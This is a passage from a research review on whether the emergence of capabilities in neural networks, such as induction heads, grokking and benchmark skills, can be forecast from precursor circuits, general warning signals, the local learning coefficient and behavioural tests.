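Dong's measurements may also have come too late to predict induction. At step 512, the previous-token score that Howe measured was still below Dong's threshold of 0.5. If Dong's scores were similar, calculating when the head crossed 0.5 required the checkpoint at step 1,000, by which time induction had appeared. The calculation would then confirm that the two dates are related but give no warning. Dong's simpler method avoids this problem by using one attention score from step 512, when no model had induction. All six predictions were again within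 25 per cent, with a median error of 12.8 per cent. These predictions are real forecasts, but a constant prediction might be equally accurate.

Dong's best evidence against coincidence comes from OLMo 1B, which has a different architecture and training data. Its ratio was 1.244, close to the frozen 1.241. However, if Dong used the same checkpoints as Howe, both crossings probably fell between 8 and 12 billion tokens, which would limit the ratio to between 1 and 1.5.

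### The argument that there is no warning

Dong presents these results as a direct counterexample to two papers. In one, *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that the previous-token head itself appears without any precursor. They studied a one-layer network with a single attention head that must output, at each position, the token before it, and asked which attention pattern a given amount of training data best supports.

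They start from a probability distribution over networks that favours small weights, then update it using *P* training sequences. By averaging over all the weights that produce the same attention pattern, they obtain a score for the pattern itself. The symmetry of the task reduces this to a competition between attending equally to every token and attending only to the previous one. The preferred pattern is the one with the lowest value of a function that is roughly

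$$S(a) = \mathrm{cost}(a) - P\times\mathrm{fit}(a)$$

where *a* measures the strength of previous-token attention.

With softmax, the usual way of turning attention scores into weights, a slight preference for the previous token adds a large penalty and improves the fit very little, while a strong preference adds only a moderately larger penalty and improves the fit a lot. The function therefore has two low points, one near equal attention and one at strong previous-token attention, with a hump between them. As *P* increases, the second low point becomes deeper. At about 300 sequences in the paper's main experiment, it becomes the lower of the two, and the preferred pattern jumps to strong previous-token attention.

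Physicists call such a jump a first-order transition. Just before the jump, the network is still at the first low point, and the depth of the other low point has no visible effect on the network's attention. Lavie and colleagues conclude that the onset of copying is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities".

The paper contrasts this with linear attention, a simplified form without softmax, where equal attention first appears through a continuous transition preceded by growing fluctuations. Previous-token attention then gradually replaces it, so someone could follow the change as it happened. Networks trained with a standard optimiser closely followed the theory for both kinds of attention. If the theory is right, whether monitoring can work depends on the architecture, and softmax attention, the most common kind, is less favourable to it.

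The conclusion is about measurements of the network, since the theory itself predicts where the jump will occur. For large *L*, the number of sequences needed grows roughly as

$$P^* \sim L\ln^2 L$$

where *L* is the sequence length. Like the equation of Aoyama and colleagues, this allows a forecast from the training settings.

Lavie and colleagues also compare separate networks, each trained on a different amount of data until it settles. A network that settles on 290 sequences may show no trace of the copying pattern, but we can't infer from this how a network with 800 sequences changes during training. Its attention weights have to change from one pattern to the other over many steps, and a researcher can measure them along the way. The objection is stronger for large language models, which mostly see new text at every step, so that data and training time increase together. But the theory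 assumes that a network settles at each amount of data, and these models don't.

Howe and Dong wait for the previous-token head to form and then predict induction, without trying to predict the head itself. So the head could help predict induction even if its own formation came without warning. Howe's results are compatible with this, since the alarm comes only after about 84 per cent of the wait for induction. Lavie and colleagues say the natural next step is to study whether the transition changes character in a two-layer transformer, where the previous-token head feeds an induction head.

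Dong also challenges the claim by Baherwani and colleagues that capabilities arise randomly. Baherwani and colleagues used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds of each. One task was to continue a sequence of digits that had already occurred in the prompt. Some of the smaller models never learned it. At both 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten models did, but at different times. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

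They then compared the first checkpoint that gave the right answer with the one before. In the earlier model, they replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the later model and left everything else unchanged. This recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model could therefore already use the right attention patterns but hadn't yet learned to produce them.

This seems to conflict with Howe's finding that five Pythia models acquired induction at the same checkpoint, but the tests were different. Howe measured the average improvement on repeated random text, while Baherwani and colleagues required one particular token to become the most likely answer to one prompt. Dong found that strict copying took about 1.27 times as long to appear as the induction mechanism. It may be that the circuit forms at a nearly constant time and that the time when models pass a harder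 test that uses it varies between seeds.

"Randomly" here means that the date depends on the seed. Baherwani and colleagues didn't test whether a measurement inside each model could predict it. The dates in Howe's 30 runs also varied by seed, and the previous-token head predicted them well, so the two results are compatible. The ten-seed Pythia models would test Dong's rule better than the six models Dong used, especially on tasks that appear after step 1,000, where a constant would often fail.

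### Beyond induction

Dong's results are less encouraging for a later capability, inferring a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. Pythia 1B learned to do this at about step 3,800, the 410-million-parameter model at about 3,900 and the 160-million-parameter model at about 12,400. The 70-million-parameter model hadn't learned it when training ended at step 143,000. All four models had induction by step 1,000. Even if this ability depends on induction, the date of induction can't explain why the 160-million-parameter model took about three times as many steps as the two larger ones, or why the smallest never learned it.

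Howe limits the claim to named capabilities with known precursors in small models, and has tested it only on induction. A signal that required no knowledge of the circuit failed Howe's confirmation test. Howe notes that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. The scoring method could test a proposed precursor, but researchers would still have to find one.

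## Do general warning signals work without knowledge of the circuit?

A quantity that changed before every phase change, whichever circuit was responsible, could serve as a general warning signal without the need for a known precursor. Researchers have proposed several such quantities, computed from the loss curve, the activity of neurons, the gradients or the shape of the loss around the current weights. Most tests use grokking because its long delay between memorising and generalising leaves plenty of time for a warning. Few proposals include a count of false alarms.

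### Early signs of grokking

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, wanted to find settings that lead to grokking without training every network for thousands of steps. They trained two-layer transformers on modular arithmetic with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. One network memorised its training data within 300 steps and generalised at about step 7,000.

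In one study, researchers took the training loss over the first 400 steps, filtered out the slow trend and measured the variance of the remaining oscillations. They then mapped the strength of these early oscillations and the accuracy on unseen data at step 10,000 across the settings. The two maps looked similar, so they proposed early oscillation as a sign of whether a network will grok.

That would give thousands of steps of notice. But a resemblance between two maps doesn't provide a threshold for raising an alarm or a false-alarm rate. Notsawo and colleagues also found that high learning rates can increase the oscillations without leading to grokking. Some of the networks that hadn't generalised by step 10,000 might have done so later.

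Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, looked instead at how much information neurons carry jointly. They used a quantity called O-information, which for *n* variables is

$$\Omega = (n-2)H(Z)+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[H(Z_j)-H(Z_{-j})\right]$$

Here *H* is entropy (uncertainty in bits), $Z$ is all the variables together, and $Z_{-j}$ is all of them except the *j*th. If three variables are copies of one coin toss, Ω is 1, which indicates redundancy. If two are separate coin tosses and the third records whether they match, Ω is −1, which indicates synergy. Any two of these variables are independent, but together they determine the third.

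Clauw and colleagues trained networks with a hidden layer of 250 neurons on modular addition. Testing every subset of 250 neurons is infeasible, so they grouped similar neurons into ten clusters, which leaves about a thousand combinations, and tracked the most synergistic and most redundant combinations during training. In networks that later grokked, synergy had a small peak early in training. Networks with much stronger weight decay never grokked and had lower synergy.

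However, the synergy peak doesn't show when the network will generalise. With a weight decay of 2, the rise in synergy led directly to generalisation. With a weight decay of 0.1, synergy rose, fell back and rose again before the network generalised. Clauw and colleagues trained five networks per setting and compared only a few settings. They say the idea needs to be tested on more models and with statistical tests.

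### When the order of two training steps matters

Yongzhong Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, a single-author preprint, proposes a signal computed from gradients. Take two batches of training examples, A and B. From the current weights, make one training step on A and then one on B. Then return to the same starting weights and make the steps in the opposite order. If the gradients didn't change from place to place, both routes would end at the same point. The "commutator defect" measures how far apart they end:

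$$\mathcal{D}=\frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}$$

where $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$ are the two end points, $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients and η is the step size. This requires no knowledge of the task beyond the training data.

Yongzhong Xu tested the defect as a warning signal on two tasks other than modular arithmetic. In one, a transformer turned commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the other, a transformer trained on only 50 strings tracked how deeply nested each bracket in a string was. The warning triggered when the defect exceeded both ten times its starting level and a fixed minimum. The warning came before generalisation in all 15 of the bracket networks that grokked and in 11 of the 12 command networks. The preprint's headline figure for commands is 11 out of 11 because it excludes the run without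 a valid warning.

For commands, Yongzhong Xu fitted the lead time to the number of steps before grokking:

$$\Delta t = 0.149\,t_{\mathrm{grok}}^{1.18}$$

This formula gives a lead of about 970 steps for a network that groks at step 1,700. For a network that takes more than about 40,000 steps, it gives a lead longer than the entire run, so it must fail for slow training. The slowest network took about 115,000 steps. The preprint reports leads of 90 to 97 per cent of training at slow learning rates. With a warning that early, one can't predict when the network will grok without already knowing how slow the run will be.

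Only two of the 29 runs in these experiments failed to grok, too few to estimate the signal's false-alarm rate. There is some evidence that the link between the defect and grokking is more than a coincidence. Disturbing the weights in a way that increased the defect made networks grok about 32 per cent sooner on commands and 50 per cent sooner on brackets, though a similar intervention had no effect in modular arithmetic. The preprint also shows that a signal can fail on a new task, since a measure of how much the weights move along a single direction changed before grokking on arithmetic and brackets, but only afterwards on commands.

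### Counting the false alarms

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, did count false alarms. At each step, they record the probability that a network gives to the right answer on each of 100 fixed training examples, and summarize the spread of these probabilities with 19 points from the lowest to the highest. Over a short window of training, they fit a simple linear rule that predicts each set of 19 numbers from earlier ones. The signal is the error of this fit, and a large error means that training has stopped following a simple pattern.

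They raised an alarm when the error exceeded ten times the run's own baseline in two windows in a row. On held-out networks trained on modular addition, they compared this rule with two others that needed only one window:

| Alarm threshold | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, one window | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times baseline, two windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
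| 20 times baseline, one window | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not given |

Under the ten-times rule, four of the ten alarms were correct, which is only slightly better than always predicting grokking, which would be right in five of the 17 runs. On another set of seeds, the same rule caught no grokking runs. Part of the lead time may also fall after the change has begun, because Wang, Ying and Kanamori date grokking from when test accuracy reaches 99 per cent. They present the signal as a way to find periods worth inspecting and say explicitly that it is not a universal early warning.

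Another proposal comes from physics, where heat capacity often peaks near a phase transition. In *From density matrices to phase transitions in deep learning*, Howe, Hennick and Corlouer (2026) derive early-warning indicators from a similar quantity in four settings. They report no lead times or false-alarm rates and no comparison with simpler methods. The range of settings is encouraging, but without those results we can't judge how useful the warning would be.

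### A probe that detected the experimenter

Before the successful forecasts of induction, Howe spent the first half of the same project looking for warning signals in 466 grokking runs. In some runs, transformers learned modular arithmetic, and in others, simpler networks learned to recognise handwritten digits. The runs came from earlier experiments in which Howe had deliberately changed when grokking happened, for example by holding the weight norm (the overall size of the weights) at a chosen value. These interventions changed the time to grokking by a factor of up to about 100.

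The most striking candidate was a spectral probe that needed no labels, and so no knowledge of the right answers, and appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning. Howe then set a criterion for confirming the result and trained fresh networks, but the probe failed to meet it. It gave false alarms on new runs in which the network had learned the wrong structure and couldn't generalise. Howe looked at individual runs and found that the probe had largely been detecting the intervention rather than the approach of grokking.

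It is easy to mistake a sign of treatment for a warning of generalisation. Suppose a treatment changes a network's internal activity at step 1,000 and also causes it to generalise at step 35,000, while untreated networks do neither. Any measure of the changed activity will separate the two groups perfectly and seem to give 34,000 steps of warning. But the measure would look the same in a treated network that never generalised, so it only identifies which networks were treated, which the experimenter already knew.

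The same doubt applies to the earlier studies. Notsawo and colleagues compared networks with different learning rates and weight decay, both of which affect oscillations as well as grokking. In the comparison by Clauw and colleagues, the networks that failed had far stronger weight decay or differently scaled initial weights. The runs that Wang, Ying and Kanamori used covered five levels of weight decay, so the signal may partly have reflected that setting. A forecaster who knew only the settings might have done as well. A fairer test would vary only the seed and include runs that fail, although such failures may be hard to produce without changing the settings.

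### Quiet monitors and changed recipes

A developer would normally tune a monitor until it stopped giving false alarms. Howe found that this tuning can make the monitor miss the event when the training recipe changes.

On the handwritten digits, a monitor that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60 per cent of the delay before grokking. It gave no false alarms on the networks that had learned the wrong structure. On fresh runs, the median warning was 18,000 steps, even though these included a weight norm absent from the earlier runs. The monitor therefore worked well in conditions broadly like those it was built for.

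Then Howe built the monitor from ordinary runs alone and applied it to runs with interventions, where its performance collapsed. The weight norm by itself did no better, with a median lead of zero. In ordinary runs, networks generalised only when their weight norm was in a certain range, so the monitor could avoid false alarms by giving no warning outside that range. The interventions made networks generalise outside it, where the monitor still gave no warning.

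A simpler probe of what the network's internal representations contain still worked after the change, with a median warning of 4,400 to 16,400 steps. But it was more prone to false alarms when unsuccessful runs looked like successful ones. Howe got the best compromise by combining this probe with a range of weight norms derived from earlier work on why these networks grok. The combination gave 12,400 steps of warning under the changed recipe and missed no events. It worked because Howe understood the mechanism, whereas a general signal is supposed to work without that knowledge.

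Thresholds fitted to the digit networks also failed on arithmetic, and vice versa. Developers change data, learning rates and model sizes between training runs, so a monitor that gave no false alarms on the last model might miss a capability in the next. Retesting the monitor on small models trained with the new setup would help, but it would take time and couldn't cover an ability that only the large model acquires.

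### What the local learning coefficient measures

The local learning coefficient has a more developed theory behind it than the other signals do. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe that studies models, such as neural networks, in which many sets of weights can produce the same behaviour.

The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape, where each location is a setting of the weights. Around a low point, we can measure the area of the region where the loss is at most ε higher. With two weights and a loss of $w_1^2+w_2^2$, that region is a disc of area πε. If the loss is only $w_1^2$, the second weight has no effect and the region is a strip of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. When ε falls to a quarter of its value, the disc's area also falls to a quarter, but the strip's falls only to a half.

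In general, the volume *V* of nearby settings with nearly the same loss behaves like

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

as ε approaches zero, apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. A weight that affects the loss through its square adds ½, one that acts through its fourth power adds ¼, and an unused weight adds nothing. A low coefficient means there are many ways to change the weights without harming the model, which mathematicians call degeneracy. Steepness doesn't matter, so $100w_1^2+w_2^2$ also has a coefficient of 1.

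Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of weights, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. They start at a checkpoint $w^*$ and take a long series of small random steps. The gradient pulls each step towards lower loss, and an additional force pulls the weights back towards $w^*$ so that they don't wander off to a better solution. The estimate depends on how far the average loss along the way exceeds the loss at the start:

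$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)]-\ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the average loss on *n* examples, and β controls how readily the random steps move to higher loss. If the loss rises with the square of a weight, random motion in that weight raises the loss by an average of 1/(2*n*β). Multiplying by *n*β gives the correct contribution, ½. An unused weight can move without raising the loss, so it contributes zero.

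In theory, λ should be measured at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training isn't at one. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, obtained stable estimates throughout training, but they describe why this works as an open problem. *From Global to Local* (2025) provides test cases in which researchers can calculate the true coefficient and check a sampling method's estimate against it. For some of these cases, one step of the exact calculation limits the size of the test network.

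### Stages found afterwards

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient at many checkpoints of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights and no neuron layers. They placed a boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off. They then looked for changes in the model's circuits and behaviour between one boundary and the next:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned how often one token follows another |
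| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use their positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads grew stronger, while the coefficient fell |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and the model gained more from earlier context |
| After 17,000 | They found no significant change |

The first four stages appeared in all five training runs with different seeds. The match with known circuits is impressive because the sampling used no information about attention heads. A second transformer, which inferred a linear rule from numerical examples in its input, also went through five stages. Standard measures of curvature missed three of its four stage boundaries. In its third and fourth stages, the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs, so a new stage doesn't always bring a gain in ability.

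Hoogland and colleagues identified these stages by smoothing the finished curve and searching it for places where the slope was close to zero, so none of the stages was a forecast. The result depends on how far apart the checkpoints are, how much smoothing they apply and how flat the curve must be to count. Once they fix these choices, the procedure is automatic, but it still uses measurements from both sides of each boundary. An observer who saw the curve flatten during training couldn't know whether it would turn, continue as before or stay flat.

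The theory explains why a jump might happen but doesn't make it easy to foresee. It concerns an idealised learner that weighs up whole regions of possible weights. Such a learner prefers the region with the lowest value of approximately

$$n\ell+\lambda\log n$$

where *n* is the number of training examples and ℓ is the loss in that region. As an invented example, let one region have a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and another a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 20. The learner prefers the first region until it has seen about 9,100 examples, then switches to the more accurate but more complex second one.

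As with the jump that Lavie and colleagues analysed, measurements at the current weights don't reveal the switch in advance, because they give the loss and coefficient of only the first region. Ordinary training also differs from this idealised learner, so Hoogland and colleagues use the theory to motivate their method, not as proof that training must follow the theory.

The method also requires a lot of computation. Estimating the coefficient at every checkpoint of this tiny two-layer model took about 200 hours on one A100, a graphics processor designed for AI. Later runs used fewer samples and took about two hours each on Google's specialised chips. The computing time can therefore be reduced a lot, but a large language model has thousands of times as many weights.

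### Single heads and particular data

A coefficient for the whole model shows that something has changed but not where. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) narrowed the coefficient either by varying only one attention head's weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed, or by measuring the loss on a particular kind of text. They applied both methods to the same type of two-layer model.

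The curves for individual heads looked similar at first and then separated. A standard clustering method, given only these curves, sorted the heads into groups that matched their functions, such as previous-token heads and induction heads. Two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on ordinary training text but different ones on computer code. The head with the higher coefficient on code was more involved in predicting patterns with punctuation and special characters.

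These refinements are closer to what a developer needs because they can at least point to the part of the model that is changing. But the clustering used each head's curve over all of training, and Wang, Hoogland and colleagues assigned functions to the heads based on their behaviour at the end of training. Choosing a kind of text also means deciding in advance which abilities to look for. The researchers can't guarantee that the values are accurate, though they have reason to believe that the ranking of heads is correct.

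### Which circuit sets off the alarm?

A general warning signal could look the same whether a model is about to learn bracket matching or something dangerous, and stopping every training run that triggered it would be very costly.

Under strict dependence, where a later circuit is useless until an earlier one exists, a general warning signal is likely to detect the earlier circuit. In the invented example with strengths *a* and *b* for the first circuit and *c* and *d* for the second, a small change in *a* initially affects the loss about 10,000 times as much as the same change in *c*. The gradient for *c* doesn't reach the size that *a*'s had at the start until the first circuit is about 60 per cent complete. Signals computed from the loss or its gradients will therefore respond to the first circuit and almost not at all to the second. Measures of neuron activity also fail to detect the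 second circuit, because *c* has hardly changed.

In hindsight, the first alarm will look like a very early warning if the second circuit later forms, and like a false alarm if it never does. Howe saw something similar in the arithmetic runs. Some networks that had the complete internal structure but couldn't generalise showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before grokking. None of the forecasters Howe tried kept false alarms within the 5 per cent limit.

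A good signal might go off again once the second circuit started to grow. In the invented example, that leaves about two units of time between the end of the first change and the middle of the second. A large model is harder to monitor because many circuits may be forming at once, and their changes could overlap. Hoogland and colleagues expect visible plateaus to separate only large-scale changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning. The circuit behind one hazardous ability could be too small to affect the curve.

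Hoogland and colleagues did find an early trace of the induction circuit. During the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed, the heads that would later form the circuit began to write to and read from the same directions in the tokens' vectors. The researchers found this with a separate measurement on pairs of heads, not with the learning coefficient, and they knew which pairs mattered because they had seen what those heads later did.

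## Can tests of behaviour predict a named capability?

The forecasts in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* relied on a known earlier circuit. A developer who can name a capability but doesn't know which earlier circuit it depends on has to forecast from how weaker models perform on a test of it. Most of the evidence about such forecasts concerns emergence across models of increasing scale rather than during a single training run.

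Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, concluded that extrapolating from smaller models' results could not predict an emergent ability. Whether that is true depends partly on how the test is scored.

### Jumps that come from the score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual improvement look like a jump. Suppose a task takes five steps and an answer counts only if every step is right. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^5$:

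| Accuracy on each step | Accuracy on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 59% |

Accuracy on each step rises by the same amount from row to row, but most of the improvement on the whole task comes at the end. On a test of 100 questions, a model in the first row would have a 78 per cent chance of getting nothing right, so it would probably look unable to do the task at all.

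Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. Accuracy jumped with scale when they required the whole answer to be right, but performance improved smoothly when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got more whole answers right than chance would explain. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, both all-or-nothing.

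They acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. If a model that gets one step right nearly always gets the others right too, 50 per cent accuracy on each step gives nearly 50 per cent on the whole task, so the scoring creates no jump. They claim only that some reported emergent abilities are artefacts, not that large language models can't have any.

Other jumps remain when researchers score the task differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, improved only after the model's loss on ordinary text fell below a threshold. This held for accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score (a squared error in the probabilities). The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and some translation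 tasks among those where performance still jumps under continuous measures.

Similar evidence comes from within single training runs. Baherwani and colleagues found that the probability of the right token stayed very small until it jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Because the jump appears in the probability itself, it isn't an artefact of right-or-wrong scoring, but the model may still have made progress earlier. A probability could rise a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, and still look like zero on a chart with a linear scale.

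### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

A continuous score can also be unpredictable for a reason unrelated to sudden learning. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced each step in calculating a multiple-choice score, across five model families and twelve benchmarks.

Multiple-choice scoring starts with the probability a model gives the right answer among everything it could write next. The scorer then discards everything except the listed options, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and counts the most probable option as the model's choice. On a set of difficult science questions, the original probability of the right answer was strongly correlated with training compute for about 90 per cent of the questions, but the rescaled probability was for only about 40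 per cent. The Brier score correlated with compute no better than the rescaled probability, and accuracy correlated less well.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because one must predict how the probabilities of both the right and wrong options will change. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 and the only other option 0.005, while a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The right answer has become four times as likely, but its share of the two options' combined probability has fallen from 67 to 44 per cent, so the larger model gets the question wrong.

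### A smooth measure must be found in advance

In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) reply to the argument about scoring. They accept that a smooth measure would show that learning is predictable, provided that someone can identify the measure before the capability appears and that it tracks that capability. They add that there isn't enough evidence to say that such a measure exists for every capability that appears suddenly.

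The unknown-target problem also applies to tests of behaviour. Nanda and colleagues could define restricted loss only after analysing the finished network. Similarly, a researcher who sees a jump can often find a score that would have risen smoothly, but may not have chosen that score in advance. The number of correct digits is an obvious score for addition, but it's much less obvious what to count if the capability is deceiving someone over a long conversation.

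For some tasks, such as Dong's parity problem, no score of the answers will help, because partial knowledge doesn't improve them.

### Counting very rare successes

An alternative is to keep the all-or-nothing score but measure it much more finely. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had a model answer the same question repeatedly until it succeeded once or twice, up to about 100,000 attempts. They estimated the model's chance of success by dividing successes by attempts. This let them distinguish a model that succeeds once in 50,000 attempts from one that succeeds once in 5,000, although both would score zero on an ordinary test.

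They trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and proposed that the success rate *P* depends on the number of parameters *N* as

$$P(N)=\exp(-cN^{-\alpha})$$

where *c* and α are constants for each task. They derived this from the smooth fall in loss with scale, assuming that the loss on every token of the answer falls at the same rate. They fitted the constants to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the result for the largest one. In their most detailed method, they made a separate fit for each question:

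| Task | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, first set of models | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Programming, second set | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Naming a film from emojis | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The paper's headline error of 0.05 per cent is the smallest of the four. A simpler fit to the whole set of programming questions was off by about 9 per cent for the same models. These are still good predictions of success rates that an ordinary test would barely detect.

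But these predictions don't reach very far ahead. Hu and colleagues increased the training data in proportion to the model's size, so the largest model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest. It still failed most of the time on every task. The experiment shows that rare successes can be predicted, but not that the same curve would hold as a model became reliable.

The method requires an automatic way to recognise correct answers. It doesn't work on multiple-choice questions, because a weak model gets far more of them right by guessing than by ability.

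### When another circuit takes over

Hu and colleagues also found that performance on five of eight artificial tasks improved faster than their formula allows. In each task, a model had to infer an unusual pattern from four examples. On the other three tasks, one or both of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so there was too little information to tell.

Hu and colleagues proved that if every step of a multi-step task follows the formula, success on the whole task grows more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step increasingly limits it. To explain faster growth, they suggested instead that a model may contain several circuits that can each solve the task, and that a different one becomes the best as the model grows.

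An invented example shows how badly this could mislead a forecaster. Suppose two circuits have success rates of $\exp(-8N^{-0.1})$ and $\exp(-20N^{-0.5})$, where *N* is the model's size relative to the smallest model:

| Relative size | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.0000002% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 0.17% | 0.18% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 14% |

A forecaster who tested models of sizes 1 and 3 would be measuring almost entirely the first circuit. Extrapolating from those results gives a success rate of 0.6 per cent at size 100, when the actual rate would be at least 14 per cent. More attempts per question would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't correct the forecast, because nearly all the successes would still come from the first circuit.

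Hu and colleagues warn that an early trend may give way to a stronger and "yet unknown" circuit. Their evidence that a second circuit explains the acceleration is weak, as they acknowledge. A formula with two circuits fitted the accelerating tasks better than a formula with one, but it has twice as many adjustable constants, and they didn't look for the circuits inside the models. They also didn't predict the acceleration in advance.

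### Fine-tuning weaker models

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used a different method to learn from models that fail a test. They fine-tuned the models, which means training them further, in this case on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuned models start to do better than chance at a lower level of capability than models that only see a few examples in their prompt, and that more fine-tuning data lowers this level further.

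They started with saved checkpoints from a 3-billion-parameter model, none of which did noticeably better than trivial guessing on the tasks. They recorded each checkpoint's loss *L* on ordinary text and used it as the measure of how advanced the model was, because models of different sizes did about equally well on the tasks when they had the same loss. They then fine-tuned copies of the checkpoints on different amounts of data and tested each copy. For a given amount of data, they described accuracy as flat until the loss falls to some value *E*, then rising in a straight line:

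$$\text{accuracy}=A\max(E-L,\,0)+B$$

Here *B* is the accuracy before the rise and *A* is how steep the rise is. The value that matters for the forecast is *E*, the point of emergence. Next, they fitted a curve for how that point moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

$$E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

Finally, they extended this curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt, to predict the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning. They checked the prediction against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which had acquired the abilities by the end of training.

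On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the actual value. To see how much notice the method could give, Snell and colleagues repeated it without the later checkpoints. They compared the compute behind the most advanced checkpoint they still used with the compute behind the first model to succeed:

| Task | How far ahead in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
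| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

These figures are for the earliest successful prediction on each task. On GSM8K, a later prediction that used more information narrowly failed, so the 3.9 may be partly due to luck. Snell and colleagues also compared several forms of the curve on the same four tasks, and the form that worked best there might not work as well on a new task.

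Snell and colleagues also predicted when Meta's LLaMA 2 models, released in 2023, would start to solve difficult programming problems from a benchmark called APPS. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 per cent of them. The researchers predicted emergence after the loss fell by another 0.15 nats, which they converted to a model with about 325 billion parameters, and probably between 250 and 500 billion. By that conversion, an error of 0.1 nats changes the predicted size by more than a factor of two. Nobody can check the prediction without a larger model trained on the same data, which Meta hasn't published.

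Even a fourfold lead in compute is small compared with the one OpenAI reported for GPT-4. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from models with a thousandth of the compute, but only for abilities that the small models already had to some degree. They say that high-stakes forecasts may need a lead that large.

Still, this method improves on waiting for the test score to rise because it can distinguish between models that all fail. It also needs only checkpoints from one training run, so a developer could try it during training. However, the developer must have enough suitable examples, and testing for a dangerous capability means teaching it to copies of the model.

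### Success in some runs and not others

All these methods treat emergence as happening at a particular scale or loss. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, showed that it can also depend on the random seed. They trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could usually do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on the loss.

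As the models got larger, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs rose gradually. The first successes appeared well before the jump, in models with only three layers or two attention heads per layer. A researcher who trained one model of each size might therefore have seen the capability emerge suddenly at a size where the chance of success had changed only slightly.

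Models learning to form English questions also formed two similar groups. An experiment that tested Qwen2.5, a family of published language models, on MMLU is less informative about emergence in large models. Instead of 80 models trained from scratch, it used one model whose last attention layer and output layer were reset 80 times, with retraining after each reset. The two groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format at all.

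If success is partly random, a forecaster should predict a probability, and failure in a few small models is weak evidence of safety. If each had a 30 per cent chance of acquiring the capability, three models would all fail about a third of the time. But training many small models could give an early warning. If each has a 5 per cent chance of success, there's a 64 per cent chance that at least one of 20 will succeed, and researchers could then study it. Snell and colleagues tested their method on published models with one training run of each size, so their results don't show how much the point of emergence varies between seeds.

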